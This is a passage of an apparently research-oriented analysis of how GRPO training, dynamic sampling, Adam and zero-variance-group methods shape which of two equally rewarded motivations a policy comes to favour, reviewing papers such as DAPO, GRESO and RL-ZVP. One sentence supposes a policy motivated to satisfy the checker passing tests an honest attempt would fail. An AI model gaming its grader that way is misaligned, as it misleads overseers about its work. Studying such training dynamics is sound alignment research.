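The calculation now uses the gap between the failure rates relative to the overall failure rate, so the pressure stays the same if both rates fall tenfold. The table shows this for groups of sixteen and equal shares of A and B.

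| Failure rates of A and B | Groups sampled per retained group | GRPO push per sampled group | GRPO push per retained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 1.2 | 0.0712η | 0.087η |
| 0.5% and 1.5% | 6.7 | 0.0093η | 0.063η |
| 0.05% and 0.15% | 63 | 0.00096η | 0.061η |
| 0.005% and 0.015% | 625 | 0.000097η | 0.061η |

Dr. GRPO's push per retained group also levels off, at about 0.015η. The drawback is the amount of sampling, shown in the second column. In the third row, a batch of 512 mixed groups requires about 32,000 sampled groups, or more than half a million rollouts. NVIDIA's limit would stop the run before it sampled that many.

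Filtering also makes the failure rate $f$ fall faster per update. In the one-parameter policy of the previous section, $f$ near the ceiling fell by an amount proportional to $f^2$ at each update, which gave the 1/t decline. Filtering divides the expected update by $M\approx Gf$, which removes one factor of $f$, so the failure rate falls by a constant fraction per update. But each time it halves, the next batch takes twice as many rollouts to fill, so the decline is still 1/t when measured in rollouts.

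### When some prompts stay hard

$M$ is an average over training prompts of very different difficulty, so a few hard prompts are enough to keep it large. Suppose some prompts have a success rate of 50% while the rest are nearly solved, and B fails three times as often as A on the nearly solved ones. The table shows the push toward A that the nearly solved prompts contribute to the average filtered update.

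| Share of hard prompts | Solved prompts at 99.9% success | Solved prompts at 99.99% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061η | 0.061η |
| 1% | 0.037η | 0.0083η |
| 50% | 0.00095η | 0.000097η |

When half of the prompts are hard, filtering only doubles the average update, and the contribution of the solved prompts shrinks with their failure rate much as it would without a filter. That contribution eventually shrinks in the same way even if only 1% of prompts are hard, because most of the retained groups then come from the hard prompts. Dynamic sampling therefore sustains the training signal from solved prompts only while all prompts are about equally close to saturation.

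Dynamic sampling fills most of the batch with prompts of medium difficulty, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes it for biasing training toward them. But the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, so each prompt's share of the average update is the same as in unfiltered GRPO. The bias comes from using one group size for every prompt. Changing the shares requires adapting the sampling to each prompt, as *Reinforce-Ada* does.

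One way to get a contrast between success and failure from every prompt in every batch is to keep sampling each prompt until both have appeared. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes this procedure to DAPO, but DAPO drops the prompt and draws another. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, the procedure requires an average of $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$ rollouts, or about 1,000 at a success rate of 99.9%. Solved prompts would no longer fade from training, but they would use most of the computing power.

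### Pressure per update and pressure per rollout

At a success rate of 99.9%, 63 unfiltered batches of 512 groups each contain about 512 mixed groups in total. Without filtering, training makes 63 small updates, each an average over about eight mixed groups and 504 groups that contribute zero, whereas with filtering it makes one update from all 512 mixed groups. Each mixed group has a weight of 1/512 in both cases, so the total push toward A is the same, about 0.061η.

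The pressure per rollout is thus unchanged to first order. The unfiltered run updates its policy 63 times while the filtered run takes a single step 63 times as long, so the unfiltered run's later rollouts come from a slightly better policy. This difference hardly matters if the steps are small. Filtering avoids computing gradients for useless groups, but only rollouts can produce the failures that distinguish A from B.

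*Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that the "steps" in reports of dynamic sampling are usually updates, and that the number of sampling steps can be, for example, five times as high. On a training curve, a filtered run may therefore appear to change a model's motivations faster when it has only used more rollouts per update. Yu and colleagues argue that the extra sampling need not add much time, since the longest responses dominate generation time, and they report reaching the same accuracy sooner with the filter. Their comparison is in hours and updates, so the average rollout may still change the policy no more than it would without the filter.

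### Equally reliable motivations

If A and B fail equally often on every prompt, the expected pressure in the simple choice between them is zero, and dividing by $M$ leaves it at zero. Sampling noise still moves the log-odds, because each mixed group adds a variance of $\eta^2w(1-w)/G$. With equal shares, a filtered batch of 512 groups moves them by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.0055η, however low the failure rate is. For an unfiltered batch at a success rate of 99.9%, the standard deviation is 0.0007η. Over a thousand updates, the typical displacement is 0.17η with filtering and 0.022η without. The filtered run uses 63 times as many rollouts, and the variance per rollout is the same.

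Filtering has a more lopsided effect on the softmax policy with four responses, where the more common motivation gains even when both are equally reliable. If A drives 75% of rollouts and both motivations fail 1% of the time, GRPO raises A's log-odds by 0.018η per sampled group and 0.122η per retained group. If both fail 0.1% of the time, the increase per sampled group falls to 0.0019η, but the increase per retained group is still 0.121η. Filtering therefore lets A keep reinforcing itself at nearly the same rate per update, when saturation would otherwise have ended this.

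In this policy, the effect of a difference in reliability shrinks with the square of the failure rate. Dividing by $M$ cancels only one of the two factors, so the effect still shrinks under filtering. If A and B have equal shares and B fails three times as often as A, the push toward A per retained group is 0.0050η at a success rate of 99% and 0.0005η at 99.9%. Filtering would therefore preserve the advantage of a more common motivation but not that of a more reliable one. Under the natural gradient, however, prevalence confers no advantage, and filtering sustains the pressure toward the more reliable motivation. As with unfiltered training, it is an open question which of these two cases is closer to a real network.

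### The effect of Adam

All of these numbers assume plain gradient steps, in which a gradient half as large moves the parameters half as far. Yu and colleagues trained with AdamW, which does not work like that. Besides its running average of past gradients, $m$, Adam keeps a running average $v$ of their squares, separately for each parameter. *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026) writes out the algorithm line by line, and its central step is

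$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant. If every gradient became 63 times smaller, $m$ and $\sqrt v$ would both shrink 63-fold, and once the averages had adjusted the step would be as long as before.

Saturation shrinks the mean gradient more than the noise, so the cancellation is usually incomplete. Going from 512 mixed groups in a batch to eight reduces the mean gradient by a factor of $M = 64$, but the gradient's standard deviation only by about $\sqrt M = 8$. If noise accounts for most of the gradient in each batch, $\sqrt v$ scales with the noise, and the average step shrinks by a factor of $M/\sqrt M=\sqrt M$. If the gradient is nearly the same from batch to batch, $\sqrt v$ scales with the mean, and the step does not shrink.

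At a success rate of 99.9% and with all prompts equally solved, the filtered push compares with the unfiltered one as follows.

| Optimizer | Filtered push per update | Filtered push per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 63 times as large | The same |
| Adam, gradient mostly noise | 8 times as large | One eighth |
| Adam, hardly any noise | The same | 1/63 |

With Adam, filtering makes less difference per update than the formula for 1/M suggests, and it reduces how much each rollout moves the policy. This is because unfiltered training makes 63 updates for every filtered one, and Adam enlarges each of those 63.

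The noisy case is probably the relevant one. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how well each new gradient aligned with Adam's running average. In supervised fine-tuning the cosine similarity was 0.997, so the two pointed in almost the same direction. In reinforcement learning it was −0.007. They attribute this to the changing policy, which alters the data at every step, but noisy batches would produce the same result.

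As noted earlier, neutral drift fades as the policy saturates under plain gradient steps, but this does not necessarily happen under Adam. Adam rescales such noise to a roughly constant size, so even without a filter, the shares of two equally reliable motivations can keep drifting at nearly the same rate per update as long as most batches still contain a failure.

The rescaling has three limits. It acts on the whole batch at once, so it does little for solved prompts while hard ones remain. It takes on the order of a thousand updates if $v$ has the common decay rate of 0.999. And it stops once $\sqrt v$ falls below ε, which is usually $10^{-8}$. In the reinforcement learning run of Mukherjee and colleagues, the standard deviation of $\sqrt v$ across parameters was $2.3\times10^{-7}$, 22 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning. If typical values of $\sqrt v$ were close to that standard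 deviation, gradients could shrink by a factor of about 20 before ε began to matter.

Plain gradient steps are also a realistic alternative to AdamW. In five of six comparisons on mathematics and science questions, Mukherjee and colleagues got a higher average score with plain steps, though often by a small margin. The unmodified calculation would apply most directly to a run that uses plain steps.

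### Updates from prompts the policy has not mastered

As some prompts saturate, the remaining ones supply more and more of the update. Two motivations that earn the same reward on solved prompts may well earn different rewards on hard ones. For example, on a programming task that the policy can barely solve, a policy motivated to satisfy the checker might pass tests that an honest attempt would fail. Careful problem-solving might equally do better than guessing what the grader wants.

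Suppose 5% of the prompts are hard, and A succeeds on 40% of attempts and B on 60%. On the other 95%, both succeed 99.9% of the time. With groups of sixteen and equal shares of A and B, about 77% of the retained groups come from the hard prompts. GRPO's average push toward B is 0.0048η per sampled group and 0.074η per retained group. If the tendency to act on B carries over fully between prompts, B also becomes more common on the solved prompts, where it succeeds no more often than A.

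The filter does not cause this shift, because it leaves the direction of the average update unchanged and the hard prompts would dominate without it. It keeps the updates large as the solved part of the training set grows. If motivations change late in a filtered run, a developer can't infer that the policy's rare failures on solved prompts caused the change.

A similar shift happens within single responses. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats every partial response as a possible starting point and derives how often training should sample each one to get the least noisy gradient. Under simplifying assumptions, that rate is proportional to how often the policy reaches the starting point, times the standard deviation of the reward from there on. In a small maze where this could be computed exactly, the best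 starting points were at first those from which the policy only sometimes reached the goal. As the policy mastered the squares near the goal, the best starting points moved back toward the entrance.

Their practical method stores the openings of successful attempts and samples new groups that continue from them. This can produce mixed groups for a problem that the policy almost always fails from scratch. It is less useful for comparing motivations, because all the rollouts in a group share the same opening and the method leaves those tokens out of the update. If the opening already commits the response to motivation A, training on the group can make responses from A more skillful, but the group contains no rollout from B to compare them with.

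### Removing, skipping and adding prompts

A single all-success group is weak grounds for removing a prompt for good, which some developers may prefer to do once the policy solves it. In groups of sixteen, a prompt with a 90% success rate produces an all-success group 18.5% of the time, so there is a better than even chance of losing it within four passes through the data. Removal also means the prompt can't correct the policy later. If updates from other prompts make a less reliable motivation more common, and success on a solved prompt drops from 99.9% to 95%, the share of its groups that dynamic sampling keeps rises from 1.6% to 56%, and the prompt returns to training by itself if it hasn't been removed.

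*LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps such prompts available because a prompt that gives no signal now may give one later. It predicts which prompts will produce mixed groups before sampling any responses, which avoids the rollouts that dynamic sampling throws away. It divides each batch between prompts whose last group was mixed and prompts that are new or whose last group was unanimous. It ranks the second kind by how often the policy solves similar prompts, judging similarity from the model's internal representations. Liang and colleagues compare it with two other predictive methods, MoPPS and DPS. MoPPS favors prompts of intermediate estimated difficulty. DPS models how the policy's performance on each prompt changes, and it ends up reusing a narrow part of the training set.

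Unlike filtering, prediction changes the direction of the average update, because the choice of prompts does not depend on the outcome of the group itself. Suppose a method samples prompts in proportion to p(1 − p), the weight that Liang and colleagues give to prompts with a mixed last group. It samples a prompt with a 99.9% success rate 250 times less often than one with a 50% success rate, and each sample still rarely contains a failure, so the pressure from a solved prompt falls with the square of its failure rate. Prediction increases the pressure per rollout on unmastered prompts and removes most of the remaining pressure on mastered ones.

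Adding harder tasks has a more direct effect because it makes failures more common. In one set of environments that Mukherjee and colleagues used, each of 260 tasks starts at the lowest difficulty and automatically gets harder during training. This can keep the policy from saturating and increase the number of informative groups per rollout. However, the new failures show which motivation does better on the harder versions, which may not be the one that was slightly more reliable on the easy versions.

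### Success rates of exactly zero or one

All the filtered pressures above depend on the policy failing occasionally. If it never fails on any prompt, $M$ is zero and the formula for the filtered update becomes 0/0. The buffer never fills, so the loop would run forever if the limit on resampling were switched off. Bay and Yearick note that larger groups do not help, since a prompt with a success rate of exactly 0 or 1 yields only unanimous groups at any size.

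Such prompts are hard to identify from data. Bay and Yearick examined a set of mathematics problems that another model had attempted 64 times each. The model solved 7.2% of the problems every time, and they count these as never able to produce a signal for that model. But a model with a true success rate of 99% on a problem would solve it in all 64 attempts about 53% of the time. Dynamic sampling can eventually get an update from that problem, but not from one the policy never fails. In that case, training can distinguish A from B only with a different task or a reward that measures more than correctness.

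## What training runs show about zero-variance groups and about filtering them

Published training runs show how often all the rewards in a group are equal, and how accuracy and training time change when developers discard such groups or find a way to train on them. None of the studies below labels rollouts by motivation, so they can show how much reward signal remains for selecting between motivations, but not which motivation it strengthens.

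### How common zero-variance groups are

Three studies counted zero-variance groups during training. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the log of a long GRPO run. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) and *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tracked the share of groups with zero variance from batch to batch. Bay and Yearick, and separately Aphale and Liu, calculated that share from success rates instead.

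| Study | Model and data | Zero-variance share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | GRPO on MATH, G = 8 | 58.8% overall, rising from 53.6% to 61.8% | Count over 16,882 training steps |
| Le and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, Qwen3-8B on DAPO-Math-17k | 30% to 99%, depending on the batch | Count per batch |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rising to about 80% | Count per training step |
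| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 Big-Math problems, no training | 44% at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 | Formula, from 64 attempts per problem |
| Aphale and Liu | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B after long fine-tuning, G = 8 | 85% at the worst point | Formula, from success on 40 test problems |

(MATH and Big-Math are collections of mathematics problems. DAPO-Math-17k is the set of about 17,000 problems released with *DAPO*.)

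A large share of zero-variance groups can mean that the policy solves most prompts or almost none, and Le and colleagues saw both. Their 8B model at first solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch, so nearly all of its zero-variance groups contained only failures, and the share fell as the model improved. As their 1.7B model trained on the easier MATH problems, its share grew because more groups contained only successes, so only this run was approaching saturation.

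The most direct record of saturation is a curve in *DAPO*, from training Qwen2.5-32B with groups of 16. It plots only the share of prompts on which every answer was correct, and this share keeps rising during training. Bay and Yearick digitized the curve and found that it levels off below one. They interpret it as the share of prompts that the policy solved on all 32 attempts. If so, all-success groups were more common in training than the curve shows, because a policy is more likely to succeed 16 times in a row than 32.

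*DAPO* also reports that the final reward on the training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on validation problems. A policy can therefore saturate on its training prompts without becoming equally reliable on new ones.

The zero-variance steps logged in *EP-GRPO* used just over 46 million tokens, or about 4,600 each. If every step consisted of one group of eight responses, that is about 580 tokens per response, a plausible length for a solution to a MATH problem. Well over half of the steps therefore probably had no reward-driven gradient. The log does not separate successes from failures.

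The Big-Math figures describe a fixed model. Bay and Yearick put each problem's observed solve rate into the formula for the zero-variance probability, which gives 59% at G = 4 and 17% at G = 64. They also drew groups directly from the 64 stored attempts and found 43% at G = 8 and 30% at G = 16, slightly lower than the formula gives at those sizes. The direct counts are better estimates because any random 16 of 64 independent attempts form a valid group of 16, whereas the formula is convex, so errors in the solve rates raise its average. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none.

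In Aphale and Liu's 85% figure, almost all of the zero-variance groups are ones where every attempt failed. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a coding model on worked solutions for 5.8 epochs before reinforcement learning, and after 200 steps of GRPO its success rate on the test problems had fallen to 2%. At that rate, all eight attempts in a group fail 85% of the time, and they almost never all succeed.

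As Nie and colleagues proved, calculating the zero-variance share from an average success rate can give too low a figure, and the error is large for another model in the same study. After equally long fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had an average success rate of 41%, for which the formula gives a zero-variance share of 1.5%. But before reinforcement learning, ten attempts at the same problem all failed about 15% of the time. Eight attempts must all fail at least as often as ten, so the true share on these problems was at least ten times the calculated one. The formula is much more accurate for the collapsed model, whose ten attempts all failed 82% of the time, close to what a uniform success rate of 2% would give.

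Bay and Yearick also simulated a complete training run at G = 8 with 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy and a starting success rate drawn from the Big-Math data. Over 150 steps, the zero-variance share rose toward one and followed the formula almost exactly (R² = 0.999), as expected, since the simulation draws its rewards from the same binomial model as the formula. Resampling until every group was mixed took 3.5 times as many groups, so about 29% of the sampled groups were mixed.

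In the simulation, practice on one prompt never affects another, which is an important difference from language models. The simulation does show how the two advantage formulas differ. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, GRPO reached an average success rate of 99% and Dr. GRPO reached 88%. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% supplied 17.0% of the total gradient size under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

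None of the measured shares implies success rates as extreme as those in some of the earlier examples. If all prompts were equally easy, the 61.8% share at the end of the *EP-GRPO* log would correspond to a success rate of about 94%. At a success rate of 99.9%, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight would be mixed, but Zheng and colleagues still found about one in five late in training. Real batches also contain hard prompts, so the policy may be nearly perfect on some prompts while the batch still has many mixed groups.

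### Discarding zero-variance groups

The best-known evidence for dynamic sampling is an ablation in *DAPO* that adds changes to GRPO one at a time and measures accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Change added | Accuracy after adding it |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 30% |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Loosen the upper clip | 38% |
| Penalize very long responses gradually | 41% |
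| Weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brings the largest single gain, but its size may depend on the order in which the techniques were added. The looser clip, for example, was added earlier and makes responses more varied. In the initial experiments without it, some groups contained nearly identical responses, which usually earn identical rewards. Dynamic sampling would probably have had more groups to replace if it had been added first.

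The gain is also less certain than it looks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 8 percentage points amount to 2.4 more correct answers per attempt at the whole set. Averaging over 32 attempts reduces the noise in evaluation but not the variation between training runs. The filtered run also sampled more data. The filter discards both all-success and all-failure groups, so the ablation cannot separate the effects of removing each.

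Le and colleagues tested dynamic sampling with equal numbers of rollouts and again with equal numbers of updates. With equal updates, the filtered runs used three to five times as many rollouts, so between a fifth and a third of the sampled groups were mixed. The table shows accuracy averaged over their six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a filter | 31.1% | 49.9% |
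| Dynamic sampling, equal rollouts | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, equal updates | 32.9% | 49.6% |

Filtering raised the 1.7B model's score by nearly 2 points with extra rollouts and lowered it by half a point without them. This is close to the earlier result for plain gradient steps, where filtering strengthens each update but does not increase the effect of each rollout.

For the 8B model, filtering did far worse than no filtering when both runs used the same number of rollouts. The filtered run made a third to a fifth as many updates, which would be a disadvantage under Adam, as calculated earlier. But this model started out failing nearly every problem, so the result is mostly evidence about all-failure groups, not about saturation.

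Zheng and colleagues also found that dynamic sampling improved average accuracy over unfiltered GRPO, most clearly on two sets of competition problems, though it required many more rollouts. Together, these comparisons support filtering in practice when sampling takes little compute, but they do not show that the policy learns more from a mixed group after filtering than before.

As explained earlier, discarding an all-success group introduces no new preference between motivations, and another prompt usually supplies the replacement. (In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, the description suggests that the same prompt gets a new group. That would give nearly solved prompts more weight than they have in DAPO.)

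The mixed groups that remain after filtering give noisy evidence about which reasoning steps are correct. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu and colleagues had another language model judge every step of a GRPO-trained policy's responses to 500 MATH problems, without seeing whether the final answer was correct. It judged 51.5% of the steps in failed responses to be correct and 6.6% of the steps in successful responses to be wrong. GRPO penalizes the correct steps in a failed response along with the errors, so it takes many failures for the effect of those correct steps to average out.

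### Avoiding solved prompts before sampling

Dynamic sampling has to generate a group before it can discard it. Zheng and colleagues wanted to avoid this wasted generation, so they tracked individual prompts over repeated passes through the data. More than 90% of the prompts with zero variance in a given pass had already had zero variance in an earlier one. But about 20% of prompts that had once had zero variance later gave mixed groups again.

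These prompts can return without any change in the policy. A prompt with a constant success rate of 97% gives a mixed group of eight about 22% of the time by chance. Some other prompts that were too hard at first did become solvable, and prompts of moderate difficulty became easy.

Their method, GRESO, uses this record to skip prompts at random before sampling. If the last $z$ groups for a prompt all had zero variance, the probability of skipping it is

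$$1-p_e^{\,z},$$

where $p_e$ is an exploration probability. With $p_e=0.5$, a prompt with three such groups in a row has a one-in-eight chance of getting another. GRESO keeps separate exploration probabilities for prompts whose groups all succeeded and prompts whose groups all failed. It adjusts them by one percentage point per step, aiming for all-success groups to make up 8.3% of the sample and all-failure groups 16.7%. Any zero-variance groups that still occur are discarded as in dynamic sampling.

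For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method cut sampling time over 1,000 training steps from 155.9 hours to 65.5, a speedup of 2.4, and total training time from 178 hours to 88. Part of the reduction comes from a simpler change, drawing only about as many extra prompts as the batch still needs. Across six combinations of model and data, the method used between a third and 70% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling, and its average accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of dynamic sampling's.

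Le and colleagues also tested GRESO and got results similar to dynamic sampling. GRESO scored 29.6% with the 1.7B model and 35.9% with the 8B model when rollouts were equal, and 32.4% and 49.0% when updates were equal. The savings that Zheng and colleagues report are therefore relative to dynamic sampling and may not hold relative to GRPO without a filter.

GRESO usually skips a solved prompt instead of generating an all-success group for it. It does not favor any kind of correct response, but like the predictive methods described earlier, it shifts the average update toward prompts the policy has not mastered. A prompt with a 97% success rate gives three all-success groups of eight in a row about half the time, and GRESO then samples it less often even though the policy still sometimes fails on it. Accuracy differences of half a point are far too coarse to show whether this affects motivations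 that nearly always succeed.

Developers can also filter once, before training starts. Aphale and Liu had a partly fine-tuned model attempt each candidate problem 16 times and kept only the problems it solved between 1 and 14 times. This rule removes problems solved 0 or 16 times, which gave no signal, but it also removes those solved 15 times, which had produced mixed groups.

| Success rate of the model that screened the problems | Chance that a problem stays in the training set |
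|---|---|
| 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 49% |
| 99% | 1% |

This kind of screening leaves almost no saturated prompts at the start, but prompts can still saturate later because the policy improves while the prompt set stays fixed. It also removes the problems where a small difference in reliability between two motivations would show up as rare failures.

### Training on all-success groups

Le and colleagues object to discarding groups that have already cost computing power. In their measurements, sampling typically took about half of each training step. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves GRPO unchanged for mixed groups but gives zero-variance groups an advantage of their own. In an all-success group, the token at position $t$ gets the advantage

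$$A_t=\alpha H_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's distribution over possible next tokens and α is a constant, 0.1 in the best runs. A token gets a larger boost if the policy was uncertain at that point. In an all-failure group every advantage is negative or zero, and uncertain positions get the smaller penalties.

RL-ZVP raised average accuracy on the six benchmarks from 31.1% to 33.9% for the 1.7B model and from 49.9% to 55.1% for the 8B model, using the same number of rollouts as GRPO. An ablation with the 1.7B model on three of the benchmarks measured each part's contribution.

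| Variant | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% |
| RL-ZVP | 49.9% |
| Without the all-success advantage | 47.3% |
| Without the all-failure advantage | 47.8% |
| Advantages of +1 and −1 instead of entropy | 46.9% |

Leaving out the all-success advantage lowers the score by 2.6 points, but nearly all of the drop comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The difference is less than half a point on the other two benchmarks. The results also depend on α. At α = 0.05 the average is no better than GRPO's, and at α = 0.3 it is a point worse. The benefit of training on all-success groups is therefore plausible but not well established.

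The last row of the table resembles the sign advantage of Nie and colleagues, which gives every success +1 and every failure −1, but here it applies only to zero-variance groups. This variant barely improves on GRPO, whereas Nie and colleagues found much higher accuracy when they used the sign advantage for all groups, with a group size of four. The results do not conflict, because the experiments differ in more than one way. Replacing the entropy with a constant also makes the updates larger. Early in training, entropy is often between 2 and 10 for the fifth of tokens where it is highest, so with α = 0.1 those tokens get advantages of 0.2 to 1, and most others get less. The ablation therefore does not show whether the entropy weighting helped or whether a smaller constant would have done as well.

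Neither method checks why a response succeeded, so one might expect them to reinforce whichever motivation is more common. A short calculation gives a different answer. Suppose a single token decides between motivations A and B, which have shares $w$ and $1-w$ and failure rates $e_A$ and $e_B$. In an all-success group, the log-odds of A change by the learning rate η, times the advantage at that token, times the amount by which A's share of the group exceeds $w$. On average that excess is

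$$\frac{w(1-e_A)}{p}-w=\frac{w(1-w)(e_B-e_A)}{p}.$$

It is positive if A is more reliable, because the more reliable motivation is slightly more common among successes than among all rollouts. It is zero if both are equally reliable, however common each is. With groups of sixteen, equal shares, and failure rates of 0.5% for A and 1.5% for B, a single all-success group has the following effect.

| Method | Average push toward A | Standard deviation |
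|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0 |
| RL-ZVP, α = 0.1 | 0.00018η | 0.0087η |
| Sign advantage | 0.0025η | 0.125η |

All-success groups contain only a little information about which motivation is more reliable. For both RL-ZVP and the sign advantage, the noise in each group is about 50 times the average push, so the accumulated push equals the accumulated noise only after roughly 2,450 groups. GRPO on mixed groups needs about four.

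At full saturation, the average push disappears and only neutral drift remains, as with the sign advantage. Over 1,000 all-success groups, this drift typically moves the log-odds by 0.27η under RL-ZVP and 3.95η under the sign advantage, as long as the shares stay near one half. The final mix of equally reliable motivations therefore depends more on chance than under GRPO.

Response length complicates this for RL-ZVP, because the objective, as Le and colleagues write it, divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. If A's correct responses are half as long as B's, the token that selects A gets twice the weight of the token that selects B, and the average update favors A even if neither ever fails. However, responses grew longer during training with RL-ZVP for both models, so any preference for short correct responses was too weak to determine the overall trend.

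In *EP-GRPO*, Yu and colleagues introduce a stronger preference by comparing each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under a frozen reference model. In an all-success group, the method rewards tokens that have become more likely relative to the reference and penalizes those that have become less likely. It measures each change against those of other tokens at a similar stage of the reasoning.

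Apply this to the token that decides between A and B. Let $z$ be the current log-odds of A against B and $z_0$ the log-odds in the reference model. The difference between the two tokens' signals is proportional to $z-z_0$, so on average the push is

$$\Delta z\;\propto\;w(1-w)\,(z-z_0).$$

If earlier training has made A more common, every all-success group makes it more common still, even if A and B are now equally reliable. An accidental lead would grow in the same way. The KL penalty pulls A back toward its share in the reference model, but Yu and colleagues give it a coefficient of only 0.001, compared with 0.2 for the new signal. The new signal rewards deviation from the reference model in successful responses and penalizes it only in failed ones, although they interpret their method as an implicit penalty on deviation.

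EP-GRPO was more accurate than GRPO, averaging 22.9% against 18.1% on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-3B, and 30.3% against 27.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The full method also changes how credit is distributed among tokens in mixed groups, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training on zero-variance groups. Raising the group size from eight to ten, a simpler way to get more mixed groups, brought the 3B model to 19.1%.

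Some of these papers also describe changes in how models reason, which are more relevant to the question of motivation. *DAPO* reports that the model almost never checked or revised earlier steps at the start of training but began to do so later. In sample responses presented by Le and colleagues, models trained with GRPO tend to try one set of values after another, while models trained with RL-ZVP more often plan their steps and double-check results. These are selected examples of problem-solving style rather than counts. A style such as double-checking may also spread because it prevents errors, so its growth is not evidence that models prefer it to equally rewarded behaviors.

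## Experiments in which equally rewarded behaviors compete

The easiest way to see which of two equally rewarded behaviors becomes more likely is to train a policy with so few possible outputs that every probability is known exactly. Experiments on language models must rely on indirect measures. Most of these experiments compare ways of solving a problem, and only a few compare goals.

### Collapse onto one of three correct outputs

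Lochab and colleagues trained a softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. Every correct output earns the same reward, and their GRPO runs had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so neither the reward nor a regularizer could favor one correct output over another. They trained for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds each.

When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one won in all five runs. The entropy among the correct outputs fell to about 16% of its maximum, which corresponds to a share of roughly 96% for the winner. With a milder starting ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the same output won every time, and entropy fell to 32% of its maximum. From an equal start, one output still dominated by the end of every run, but the winner varied, with one output winning three runs and the other two winning one each. If all three had equal chances,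 a split at least this uneven would occur 63% of the time, so sampling noise is enough to explain which output won.

The total success rate stayed high throughout, but Lochab and colleagues do not discuss whether concentration slows as failures run out. The ordinary-gradient formulas given earlier suggest that it does. Let $f$ be the failure rate, let $y_i$ be each correct output's share of the successes, and suppose the 17 wrong outputs are equally likely. Dividing the growth rate of the log-ratio by the rate at which failures disappear gives

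$$\frac{d\log(\pi_1/\pi_2)}{d\log(1/f)}=\frac{y_1-y_2}{(1-f)\left(\sum_i y_i^2+\frac{1}{17}\right)}.$$

The learning rate and GRPO's rescaling of the advantages both cancel out. From a 4:2:1 start, the leading output accounts for 96% of successes once the failure rate has fallen roughly thirtyfold. Near the ceiling, the failure rate declines as 1/t, so another thirtyfold fall takes about thirty times as many steps. The leading output's share keeps growing as failures become rarer, but it would look almost flat on a plot against training steps.

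When the correct outputs start equally likely, sampling noise first has to create a lead. By the same formula, a small lead in the log-ratio then grows about sevenfold for each tenfold fall in the failure rate. Lochab and colleagues attribute the result to whichever output came up most often in the first batch. However, only a group with both successes and failures can create a lead, and the first batch may well have contained no failures. If the stated ratios are the weights before normalization, with 0.01 for each wrong output, the policy already succeeds 94.6% of the time at the equal start, and a group of eight would contain no failures 64% of the time.

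This policy has a separate logit for each output, as the self-reinforcement theorem assumes. The experiment therefore supports the theorem in that setting, but it cannot show whether the theorem describes a language model better than the rival theorem, in which GRPO is neutral.

An entropy bonus kept the correct outputs balanced but also made wrong outputs more common. When every rollout in a group succeeds, the bonus raises the probability of rare wrong outputs along with that of rare correct ones. Lochab and colleagues' method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), instead gives more of GRPO's advantage to rarer correct outputs. It kept the three correct outputs nearly equally likely while the total success rate stayed close to 100%.

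### Late drift in a simulation with twelve solutions

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated a policy with 12 possible solutions. Eight are correct, earn the same reward, and belong to three strategies. They count a run as fixated when one solution has at least 75% of the probability and one strategy has at least 90%. With GRPO and batches of 16, the median run fixated after about 4,700 of 5,000 steps, but no run fixated with batches of 64. STaR collapsed onto one solution almost immediately, and DPO evened out the probabilities of the strategies, as their theory predicts.

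Sampling noise could explain why drift is slower with larger batches, but it is unclear where noise could come from so late in a run. Each algorithm was simulated in two ways. In the replicator version of GRPO, every correct solution has the same fitness regardless of the batch, so noise cannot change the ratios between them. Failures also disappear quickly in this version, because each step multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{-0.15}$, making them about $10^{13}$ times smaller by step 200.

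The other version samples a group of solutions and subtracts the group's mean reward, so it makes no update when all of them are correct. Drift after thousands of steps would therefore require either continued failures or a source of noise missing from the description. The fixation times are weak evidence that the shares of equally rewarded solutions keep drifting once a policy is fully saturated.

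### UCPO in language models

Lochab and colleagues also trained three language models on 10,000 competition problems, with a group size of eight. They measured Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and Pass@64, the share of problems with at least one success in 64 attempts. The averages over five mathematics benchmarks follow.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
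|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

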